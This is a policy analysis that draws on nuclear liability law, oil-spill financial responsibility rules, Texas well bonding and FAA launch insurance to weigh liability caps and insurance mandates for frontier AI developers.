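In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, but many hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. They pooled their money to offer $60 million for reactors, which was still too little for a serious accident. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress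 they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability. Those witnesses stood to gain from a limit, but the shortage of insurance was real.

The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with promises from the operators. After an accident at any large reactor, the owners of all large reactors would pay up to $5 million per reactor. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the promises came to $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, they covered the full $560 million, and the government no longer owed anything for large reactors. The promised payments have since grown many times over, and the cap has risen with them. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

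Private insurance has hardly contributed to that growth. Insurers offered $60 million of cover in 1957, equivalent to $546 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million in 2019. They did not increase cover in real terms despite six decades with few large claims, which is a reason to doubt that AI cover will grow much once insurers know the risk better.

### Following a $50 billion accident through the layers

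Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $50 billion of damage to the public. The operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is legally liable, so victims can claim against the operator without working out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a valve supplier was at fault. This is called channelling. A single federal court, in the district where the accident happened, can hear all the claims.

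The commission may also declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radioactive material that has probably done substantial damage outside the plant. Defendants then lose most of their usual defences, including the defence that they took reasonable care. Victims must still prove their losses and that the release caused them.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), the money currently comes first from $500 million of private insurance for each site, then from reactor owners' payments of up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, and then from a surcharge of up to 5%. The owners' payments are called retrospective premiums because they are owed only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the owners split the bill equally across all the reactors.

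| Part of the $50 billion | Who pays | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | 0.50 |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | 15.01 |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | 0.75 |
| Everything above the cap | Victims, unless Congress votes to pay them | 33.74 |

Victims can therefore count on about a third of their losses. Each company pays $165.9 million per reactor in retrospective premiums and surcharge, whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's, so a company with 20 reactors pays $3.3 billion. Operators also bear some of the first $500 million, because American Nuclear Insurers passed 27% of its risk in 2019 to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the nuclear utilities own.

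The law limits owners' retrospective premiums to about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $15.0 billion would take more than six years. If owners paid at the end of each year, the payments would have a present value of $13.5 billion at Circular A-4's 3% discount rate and $11.8 billion at 7%. Earth Track, which monitors energy subsidies, criticises official descriptions of the pool for ignoring this delay and the fact that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

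Some owners might also fail to pay. American Nuclear Insurers would advance no more than $30 million, or 0.2% of the total, to cover defaults after one accident. Defaults would be most likely if the accident led the government to close other reactors, as Japan did after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, because owners would lose their income just as their payments came due. An AI pool would have the same weakness if the government responded to a catastrophe by suspending every frontier model.

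The court must approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, so that the earliest claimants do not use it all up. If damages are likely to exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate and a plan for full compensation. Congress has promised to consider such a plan, but it has set no money aside and could refuse.

An accident of this size is within the range of operators' own estimates. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the costliest accident at each of five plants, and these ranged from $6 billion at Nine Mile Point in rural New York to $57 billion at Fermi in Michigan. The Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion in damage.

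### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The pool has never had to collect retrospective premiums. The worst American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the limit of the plant's own policy. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor's advice to evacuate, gave families money for food and lodging, and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

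Claims over illness went much worse for residents. The commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so defendants kept their legal defences. About 2,000 people who blamed radiation for their illnesses lost in court, mainly because they could not prove that they had received a large enough dose. The litigation ended in 2003. The system paid quickly for obvious losses but did little for people who could not prove causation. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would probably also struggle to prove it.

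Channelling has not made litigation cheap either. Between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, including $371 million on investigating and defending claims. Many of these claims involved workers or routine emissions, so legal costs might be a smaller share of the total after a real disaster. Even so, an analyst should not assume that a strict liability statute for AI would remove most legal costs.

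### Whether insurers made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers adjusts each plant's premium for its risk. Reactor size and location matter most, since an accident at a large reactor near a city would do more damage. The plant's operating record also counts. The pool's engineers inspect and rate each site, and a poor rating can lead to a surcharge. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the commission's assessments and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body.

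The correlation suggests that insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, although they may be relying partly on the commission's findings. It does not show that the surcharges improved anything. The commission licenses every reactor, keeps inspectors at each plant and can order an unsafe one to shut down. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was $1.1 million a year, which is about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a little over a day by selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. An operator would therefore lose far more from a two-week shutdown than from a doubling of its premium.

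Property insurance may have done more for safety than liability insurance. The commission requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up a plant after an accident. NEIL sells this cover and requires its members to belong to INPO, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites a case in which INPO helped force out a utility's two top executives by taking its unheeded warnings to the board and the commission. The utility was Philadelphia Electric, and the commission had already shut its Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had influence, but the shutdown had made its warnings hard to ignore.

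Every commercial reactor has been subject to both federal licensing and private inspection, so researchers cannot study reactors that were insured but unlicensed. An analyst should credit liability insurers with only a small part of the industry's safety record, and should not use that record to predict what insurance alone would do for AI.

The evidence that insurers recognised the danger is better. According to Trout, a 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were allowing for one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A government study had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review found that the insurers' figure had been closer. Part of the premium may have been a charge for uncertainty, but the insurers' figure was still more useful for safety planning.

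### What the cap is worth to operators

The cap saves operators money if they would otherwise have to insure against or pay for larger losses. Economists call this a subsidy, even though the government has paid nothing towards accidents at large commercial reactors. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the best-known estimate. They fitted a curve to the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then used it to estimate the likelihood of losses in between. They valued the cap at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, and at about $22 million after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988.

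Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied in a comment, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office gave a still lower figure of about $600,000 per reactor per year, but warned that it was uncertain because nobody can estimate the chance of a very large accident with much confidence.

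Other government estimates do not settle the matter. Grist quotes an Energy Information Administration figure of about $30 million per reactor a year. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, cites a 1975 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

| Estimate | Value per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | About $22 million |
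| Energy Information Administration (1991 dollars) | About $30 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, correcting the $60 million | $6–15 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, correcting the $22 million | $2–6 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $0.6 million |
| General Accounting Office (2001 dollars) | $0.3–0.4 million |

Some of the spread arises because the cap changed. Most of it probably comes from differences in the assumed probability of accidents that have never happened in the United States. Today's cap would leave $33.7 billion of a $50 billion accident unpaid. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of such an accident each year, the cap would be worth about $22 million a year per reactor. At 1 in 56,000, it would be worth $0.6 million.

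With 95 reactors, odds of 1 in 1,500 would mean a $50 billion accident somewhere in the country about every 16 years. None has happened in more than 60 years of commercial operation, so $22 million looks too high unless much of it reflects far larger accidents or the extra that insurers charge for uncertainty. The operators' estimates may be too low. Fermi's figures, for example, imply about $290,000 a year, but they cover only one kind of accident and depend on its engineers having estimated the odds correctly.

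Original premiums can also overstate what insurers charge for the risk, because part of the money may be refunded. American Nuclear Insurers sets aside about three-quarters of each premium for claims and refunds part of that amount ten years later if claims have been low. In 2018 it returned 92% of the amount it had set aside from premiums in 2008.

The result also depends on what would happen without the cap. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* reports that Rothwell later concluded the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy, partly because bankruptcy would limit an operator's liability anyway. If the operator in the $50 billion accident has $5 billion in assets, it would lose all of them without the Act but pay $165.9 million under it. The cap therefore saves it at most $4.8 billion, rather than $33.7 billion. At odds of 1 in 56,000, that saving is worth $86,000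 a year instead of $600,000.

In this example the Act also leaves victims better off, because they receive $16.3 billion from the pool instead of $5 billion from the operator's assets. Their gain comes from the required cover and the other operators' payments, and Congress could have required both without capping liability.

### Whether the design would carry over to AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would adapt the nuclear system to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon or the target. Only the developer would be liable, strictly and up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent such events, and that insurance would make them pay in advance for risks they tend to underestimate.

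Making one company liable should help insurers, because cloud providers, chip makers and customers would not all need separate policies against the same catastrophe. Under Price-Anderson, the reactor's operator pays, and its insurance also covers the reactor's designer. Trout would instead make the company that designed the AI model liable and release the business that runs it.

Making the developer exclusively liable could make businesses less careful about dangerous decisions that are theirs to make. If a power company gave an AI agent control of its grid against the developer's advice, exclusive liability would spare the power company from paying for a resulting blackout. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This is reasonable for an agent that escapes everyone's control, but the power company still decides what to connect the agent to.

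A liability cap is also harder to justify for AI than it was for reactors in 1957. Frontier developers have raised and spent enormous sums without one, so Congress does not need a cap to create the industry. An insurance policy's limit already caps the insurer's loss, however much more the developer might owe, which weakens Trout's argument that premiums would be prohibitive without a liability cap.

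An AI pool would have far fewer contributors. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match what 95 reactors provide at $158 million each. If one developer failed, the AI pool would lose a fifth of its cover, whereas the nuclear pool loses about 1% when a reactor closes. The difference is smaller when companies are counted instead of reactors, because the largest American nuclear operator runs more than a fifth of the reactors.

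Nuclear engineers also have better models of how losses occur. They trace the chain of pump, valve and power failures that could lead to a meltdown, and use equipment records to estimate the chance of each step. A reactor design stays in use for decades, so the records remain relevant. Frontier developers replace their AI systems every few months and have no comparable records of how often a safeguard fails against a determined attacker.

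Insurers have covered reactors despite having little accident data, relying largely on underwriters' judgment, so poor data need not rule out AI insurance. Each nuclear site has $500 million of cover, about the most that Trout expects insurers to sell an AI developer. But the nuclear premium is only about 0.2% of the limit, compared with 6–10% for AI.

A reactor accident also starts at a known site with a known operator. Investigators can measure the release, and insurers can count the people and buildings nearby when they set the premium. An AI model can run in thousands of places at once, and after an AI-assisted attack it may be unclear which developer's model the attacker used. Channelling spares victims from sorting out blame among a reactor's operator and suppliers, but victims of an AI-assisted attack would still have to work out which AI company to sue.

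The biggest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI here is licensing. A nuclear operator must have Price-Anderson cover to keep its licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises safety whether or not an accident would exceed the cap. Frontier AI has no federal licence, so Congress would need another way to make developers pay into a pool, and some agency would have to decide which events counted as critical AI occurrences. Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation and expects insurers to lobby for stricter rules. An analyst who includes a capped option should score it alone and with the pre-release safety rule, because nuclear power has never had a liability cap without licensing.

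### How much care a cap would cost

Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that once liability reaches its limit, an operator has less financial reason to prevent a very large release than a smaller one. In nuclear power, other losses partly restore that incentive. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid on liability claims, and the owner also lost a new reactor. An AI-assisted epidemic would leave the developer's data centres intact, although the developer might lose its customers and its permission to operate.

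A low liability cap could be very harmful. One variant of the pool in this comparison caps liability at the pool's total of $11 billion. The responsible developer would then pay at most $2 billion itself, and its insurer would pay $1 billion. If the premium tracked expected claims, the developer would in effect bear both amounts, for an exposure of $3 billion. In the worked case, a developer with $130 billion in assets and that exposure would spend nothing on care, and society would lose $5.7 billion a year, or $6.3 billion under the alternative risk function.

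Trout has a much higher cap in mind. A cap well above a firm's assets doesn't weaken its incentive to take care, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to those assets. Trout adds that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less AI work without making them more careful. Perhaps no AI startup had that much in 2024, but Anthropic now has about $210 billion. If a developer had $500 billion that courts could reach, a $200 billion cap would reduce its spending on care in the worked case from $1.15 billion to $0.69 billion a year and cost society about $1 billion a year.

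Neither risk function supports the claim that spending on care stops rising once exposure reaches $200 billion. Under both, raising exposure from $200 billion to the full $1,000 billion more than doubles that spending and cuts the risk by at least two-thirds. Trout could still be right if developers ran out of useful precautions to buy, perhaps because there were too few qualified safety researchers. If spending beyond $0.6 billion a year did nothing more to reduce the risk, developers would take the same care at any exposure above $166 billion, and a $200 billion cap would do no harm.

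Removing the cap would not provide money for victims either. Japan holds nuclear operators liable without limit, but it required only about $1.1 billion of cover. After Fukushima, the plant's owner could not pay for the damage, so the government set up a compensation body with up to 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) in bonds and contributions from other nuclear utilities. Japan thus created an industry pool only after the accident, and the public took on much of the financial risk.

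## What oil-spill and bonding rules show about required proof of funds

American law on oil spills also leaves a gap between what a company can owe and what it must prove it can pay. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The Act combines strict liability with required proof of funds, as the mandatory insurance option for AI would. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster caused a loss more than 400 times the largest amount the Act requires an offshore operator to prove it can pay.

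### How the Oil Pollution Act works

Under the Act, the company responsible for a ship or well must pay for cleaning up a spill, for damage to natural resources, and for income lost by people who depended on those resources. A hotel can claim for cancelled bookings even if no oil touched its property. The strict liability options for AI leave out this kind of loss. The only defences are an act of God, an act of war and the acts of certain third parties. An AI statute that copied the third-party defence could excuse a developer whenever a criminal used its model.

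The Act caps liability, but the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* explains that a company loses its cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the response. An AI law could use the same exceptions, though the one for breaching safety rules would have no effect until there were federal safety rules for AI.

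The table shows the limits after the inflation adjustments that took effect in 2023. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) sets the offshore cap, and the Coast Guard sets the others.

| Source of the spill | Cap on liability | Proof of funds |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker of 95,000 gross tons | $237.5 million ($2,500 per ton) for cleanup and damages together | $237.5 million |
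| Offshore well or platform | $167.8 million for damages; no cap on cleanup costs | $35–150 million, depending on the largest possible spill |
| Onshore facility | $725.7 million for cleanup and damages together | None |

A large ship must carry a certificate of financial responsibility, and the Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels) and OPA 90 Limits of Liability* keeps the required amount in line with the ship's liability cap. The most a company must show it can pay for an offshore facility is less than its cap on damages, and it also owes all cleanup costs. Even the amount required of a large tanker is low for a bad spill. Cleanup and natural resource damage from the Exxon Valdez, a tanker of that size, cost about $5 billion in 2011 dollars.

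Fixed dollar amounts also lose value. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* says that raising the caps with inflation preserves their deterrent effect. But the offshore cap was still $75 million in 2011, when adjusting for 21 years of inflation would have raised it to about $125 million. An AI mandate would need automatic adjustment, probably for more than inflation, because the industry's revenue and the possible harm may both grow much faster than prices.

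### Claims against guarantors and the trust fund

Proof of funds helps victims only if they can reach the money. An insurer or other guarantor that covers a ship's liability for spills must accept claims directly from people harmed by one. It can refuse to pay if the shipowner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, but otherwise it has few defences that the owner lacks. For offshore facilities, private claimants can generally claim directly from the guarantor only when the operator is insolvent.

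When the Coast Guard introduced the new certificates in the mid-1990s, the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's shipping refused to act as guarantors because they disliked this exposure. New companies formed to sell the guarantees, and tankers kept calling at American ports. This suggests that supply can appear once the law creates demand, which is mildly encouraging for an AI mandate. But the new guarantors knew how often tankers spilled oil, and the shipowners' usual insurance still covered most of the risk.

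Disputes over when an incident began would matter more for AI than for oil spills. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management announced in *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2026) that offshore guarantors will be liable only for incidents that begin while their guarantee is in force. It is usually possible to work out when an oil leak began. But suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, a criminal uses it to plan an attack in 2028, and people fall ill in 2029. If the developer changed insurers each year, each insurer could argue that the incident began in a year it did not cover. An AI mandate should specify whether the date of release, misuse or injury determines which insurer is liable.

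The Act also provides the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for emergency cleanup and for claims that the responsible company does not pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024 but can spend no more than $1.5 billion on one spill. Its main income was a tax of 9 cents a barrel on oil, which the IRS confirms expired on 31 December 2025. The fund still earns interest, which in recent years has exceeded its spending.

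Careful and careless companies paid the same tax per barrel into the oil-spill fund, so the tax gave them no reason to prevent spills. A tax on computing power to finance an AI compensation fund would have the same defect.

### Why BP could pay

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a leak from BP's well that lasted nearly three months. BP and the other companies involved paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. The Act can require an offshore operator to prove it can pay $150 million, which is 0.2% of that amount. The mandate in this comparison would require $1 billion for a $1,000 billion catastrophe, or 0.1%.

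BP could pay because it was rich and stayed in business. It had self-insured, and it raised money by selling assets and suspending its dividend. Its 2016 settlement with the federal and state governments also let it pay over many years, and one of the penalties still brings the trust fund $76 million a year until 2031. Much of the money therefore came from oil that BP sold after the well exploded.

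BP also had reasons to cooperate. It waived the $75 million cap on damages, but it might have lost the cap anyway for gross negligence, which a federal judge found in 2014. It also wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, where the government controls the leases. After talks with the Obama administration, BP promised $20 billion for an independent claims office. By February 2011 the office had paid $3.4 billion on about 256,000 of the 680,000 claims submitted. Many claimants complained of delays and refusals, and the office struggled to decide how closely a lost profit had to be connected to the spill.

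A frontier developer could be in a similar position after an accident of this size. With roughly $210 billion, Anthropic could pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill three times over, and it would probably want to keep the government's goodwill. It is less certain that it could also pay out of future earnings, because a developer's models might lose their value after an accident, whereas BP's oil fields kept theirs.

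### If a small operator had drilled the well

In 2011, the presidential Oil Spill Commission warned that a company with less money might have gone bankrupt long before paying for all the damage. Suppose an operator with $2 billion in assets and no partners had caused the same $67 billion loss under today's rules.

| Source of money | Amount ($ billion) | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's assets | 2.00 | 3.0% |
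| Guarantee | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| Trust fund | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nobody, unless Congress pays | 63.35 | 94.6% |

Removing the cap on damages would not change the figures in this table, because the operator would already have lost everything. The commission therefore recommended raising the cap and the required proof of funds together. If the rules had required the operator to have a $20 billion guarantee, victims would have recovered about 35% of their losses.

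Critics objected that small companies could not buy so much cover and would have to leave the Gulf. Even at a premium of 1% of the limit, $20 billion of cover would cost this operator $200 million a year, a tenth of its assets. In September 2010 the reinsurer Munich Re advertised cover of $10–20 billion. Others argued that a company that cannot pay for its accidents should not be drilling. The commission saw some merit on both sides and suggested phasing in higher limits, or a mutual pool whose premiums varied with each company's risk. In the summer of 2010 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the offshore cap, but the Senate did not vote on the bill.

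Small operators often have richer partners, and the Act makes every company that holds the lease liable. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of BP's well, paid BP $4 billion to settle its share. An AI statute could similarly hold a small developer's largest investor or cloud provider liable, if that company had some control over safety. A partner without that control could do little except refuse to deal with small developers.

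### What happened when Texas required bonds

Deepwater Horizon shows who can pay after a disaster, but a single accident can't establish whether requiring proof of funds prevents accidents. The best evidence on prevention comes from smaller onshore oil and gas companies. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that required every operator to post a bond or equivalent security. Most operators could cover all their wells with a bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. If an operator abandoned a well without plugging it, the state could claim on the bond. Premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

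Texas phased in the rule, which made it possible to measure its effects. Operators renew their licences every year in a month the state assigns, and each had to post its bond at its first renewal after February 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that did not yet need them, when both faced the same oil price. He also compared Texas with Louisiana to check for national trends.

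| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Operators leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up 5–7 percentage points |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of operators | Down about 5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among operators that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

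Most of the companies that left were very small. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28.3% left that year, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Larger companies with better environmental records took over many of the small operators' leases, so most of the oil was still extracted.

The findings on exits are the strongest because they use each company's own deadline. The blowout findings are weaker. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so his online appendix uses statewide totals and measures the change from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law. Something else in Texas could have reduced blowouts at that time, though he reviewed the state's other new oil and gas rules and found them mostly procedural.

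The bonds changed behaviour without covering the full cost of cleanup. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds paid for only a sixth of Texas's well cleanup in 2015. Even a small bond can keep out some of the worst operators, because a bonding company will not issue a bond to an operator it expects to default.

That screening would have much less effect on frontier developers, since the largest could easily obtain a $1 billion guarantee. The mandate in this comparison applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would not cover the companies most like the small Texas operators. If it did, it would probably push some of them out of the market and leave a few giants. That could improve safety if the giants are more careful, but the analyst would have to count the lost competition as a cost.

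Small producers also objected that they could not afford the bonds. In 2003 the Texas House Research Organization summarised the argument for repealing parts of the law, which was that many had been unable to find a bond at a reasonable price since the attacks of September 2001. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* reports that in March 2026 the Interior Department proposed replacing a rule on proof of funds that it had adopted only two years earlier. An analyst should not assume that an AI mandate would keep its original strength for decades.

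### When an insurer charges more for a leaky tank

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White came closer to isolating the effect of premiums in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). Federal rules require the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for a leak, typically up to $1 million. Many states set up public funds that satisfied this requirement and charged owners much the same regardless of their tanks' condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money and stopped accepting new claims in 1995, so owners had to find private insurance, which cost more for old tanks that were likely to leak.

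Yin and his co-authors used 14 years of records on individual stations to compare Michigan with nearby states that kept their funds. They found that Michigan's switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, it prevented more than 3,000 leaks and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Owners facing higher premiums closed or replaced their worst tanks before they leaked.

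Owners in both groups of states had to show proof of funds, so the study's 20% figure measures the effect of tying the price of cover to risk, not the effect of an insurance mandate. The Michigan result supports the worked case's prediction that premiums increase care only if they track risk.

Insuring tanks is also much easier than insuring AI. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form and use data on thousands of past leaks to estimate how much each matters. Replacing the tank was an obvious and fairly cheap remedy.

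### Moving the danger to a company with no money

The worked case showed how a parent can cut its liability by moving risky work into a poorer subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this pattern across American industry in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They used workers' exposure to carcinogens to identify industries where lawsuits over slow-developing diseases were likely. They estimate that between 1967 and 1980, as courts expanded liability for such diseases, the number of small companies in hazardous industries grew by about 20% more than it otherwise would have.

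This evidence is indirect because Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies and did not trace particular hazards from one owner to another. Other factors affecting hazardous industries could have caused some of the growth. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the transfers, using twenty years of data on most American onshore gas wells and coal mines. It finds that well-funded companies sell their dirtiest sites to operators that cannot afford to clean them up. Regulators then enforce the rules less strictly, because a large penalty could bankrupt the new owner and leave the public responsible for the site.

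Frontier developers could make similar transfers more easily than an oil company can. Moving a gas well to a new owner requires a sale and a state permit, but moving a model to a thinly funded subsidiary may take little more than a contract and a copied file. A mandate that applied only to the company operating the model would encourage such transfers. It should also cover the company that trained the model and any parent that controls it, and keep the original developer liable after a sale. Similarly, under offshore oil law, a company that sells its lease can still have to pay for removing old platforms if the buyer fails.

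### Which effects to expect for rare disasters

Some of these effects do not depend on how often accidents happen. A bond costs money every year, so a company that cannot afford it leaves the industry even if the accident it covers has never occurred. The incentive to move hazards elsewhere depends on how much a company could lose, so it should be stronger for AI catastrophes than for the diseases Ringleb and Wiggins studied, provided developers expect courts to hold them liable.

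The reductions in accidents are much harder to apply to AI. Leaks and abandoned wells are common enough for insurers to learn which customers are risky, and for researchers to check whether premiums reduced accidents. A simple before-and-after study needs about 220 accidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall. Five developers that each ran the 0.385% yearly risk in the worked case would together cause a catastrophe about once every 52 years, so the first period would have to last more than 11,000 years.

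Texas blowouts are closer to catastrophic AI accidents, since they are sudden and can be deadly. But before the law, Texas had about 0.8 blowouts a month for every 100 active rigs, a far higher rate than anyone would tolerate for AI catastrophes.

Trout gives a reason why insurance might reduce catastrophes by more than these studies suggest. Customers punish companies whose products hurt them, so insurance adds little there. Markets discipline companies much less when the victims are outsiders and the accident is so rare that managers ignore it, which leaves more for an insurer to correct. Wells and tanks also mostly harm outsiders, so the studies fit the first of these conditions. But they don't show whether an insurer would judge a very rare risk better than the managers do.

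An analyst could measure a mandate's effect on precautions instead of waiting for catastrophes, by checking whether developers run more tests for biological misuse afterwards and whether independent testers break their safeguards less often. These measures correspond to the rule violations that Boomhower counted. They would show whether insurers had changed developers' behaviour, but not how many catastrophes the change had prevented. For a Circular A-4 analysis, the 20–25% reductions in leaks and violations are best used as the optimistic case, with no reduction as the pessimistic one.

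### Setting the amount by maximum probable loss

Congress could set the amount of required coverage itself, as it did for offshore wells, or have an agency calculate it. Under a 1988 law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for commercial rocket launches, which is the largest loss to the public that it can reasonably expect from a launch. Its rules define "reasonably expect" as a probability of at least one in ten million.

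The FAA identifies the ways the rocket could fail and the chance of each. It estimates where the debris would land, how many people would be there and what property it would hit, then puts a dollar value on the casualties and damage. Suppose the FAA calculates a one-in-ten-million chance of 20 or more casualties. At $3 million per casualty, plus $15 million of property damage, the company must show it can pay $75 million. The FAA was still using the $3 million figure in 2012, when the Government Accountability Office criticised it as out of date. At $10 million per casualty, the same launch would need $215 million.

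The law never requires a company to show more than $500 million for claims by the public, or more than the amount of insurance available on the world market at a reasonable price, whichever is less. Congress also conditionally promised that the government would pay claims above the required cover, up to a further limit.

The method gives stable answers for rockets because very large losses are extremely unlikely. Debris covers a limited area, and the FAA can keep launches away from cities. AI losses might be distributed very differently, as the next table illustrates with two invented formulas. For the rocket, the chance of a loss greater than L million dollars is 0.001 × 10^(−L/25) per launch, so every extra $25 million makes the loss ten times less likely. For the AI developer, the chance of a loss greater than L billion dollars is 0.005/L per year, so a loss ten times larger is ten times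 less likely.

| Probability threshold | Rocket | Rocket, if the risk is ten times higher | AI developer | AI developer, if the risk is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 million | $50 million | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $75 million | $500 billion | $5,000 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | $125 million | $50,000 billion | $500,000 billion |

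At the FAA's threshold, underestimating risk tenfold changes the required cover by a quarter for the rocket but tenfold for the AI developer, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least a factor of ten. Requiring $50,000 billion of cover for AI would also be useless, because that is more than the United States produces in a year. The worked case has the same problem, since a developer with a 0.385% yearly chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm would have to show at least $1,000 billion of cover at any threshold stricter than about 1 in 260.

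An AI mandate modelled on the launch law would therefore set the requirement at one of that law's upper limits. Every developer would have to show proof of $500 million in coverage, or as much as the market would sell, regardless of its calculated probable loss.

The FAA's practice of setting the amount for each licence is more useful. An agency could require $1 billion in proof of funds for every new model, then lower the requirement to $500 million if independent testers could not get past the model's biological and cyber safeguards. At a premium of 6% of the limit, passing the tests would save the developer $30 million a year. This would reward safety directly, without relying on insurers to adjust their prices. The agency would need reliable tests, but it would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

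The required amount also depends on whether the requirement is meant to pay victims or prevent accidents. Maximum probable loss measures what victims might need but does not account for how much the company already has at stake. In the worked case, with premiums equal to the expected claim and before the costs of insurance, the first $1 billion of cover saves society $26 million a year if the developer has $130 billion, but $128 million if it has $60 billion. A requirement meant to prevent accidents should therefore be larger for the poorer developer, even if both could do the same harm. That would be hard to defend politically because it would look like a penalty on the smaller company.

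## Sorting premiums, damages and safety spending into costs, benefits and transfers

Once a mandate has a dollar amount, the analyst has to decide which of the resulting payments are costs and which are only transfers. The right test here is Circular A-4's, whether a payment uses up resources, and under it part of almost every insurance premium is a transfer. GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005) defines a transfer payment differently, as one that requires no goods or services in return. No premium could meet that definition, because the developer gets coverage for it.

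| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added safety spending | Cost | Engineers and computers do this work instead of other work |
| Avoided harm | Benefit | People and property survive, whether or not anyone could have sued |
| Damages paid | Transfer | Victims gain what the developer loses |
| Expected claims within a premium | Transfer | The insurer collects the victims' compensation in advance |
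| Premium loading | Part cost, part transfer | Inspectors and brokers use resources; taxes and excess profit do not |
| Capital held in reserve | Part cost, part transfer | Investors still own the money, but it may finance less useful things |
| Litigation | Cost, apart from the award or settlement | Lawyers, experts and judges spend time on it |
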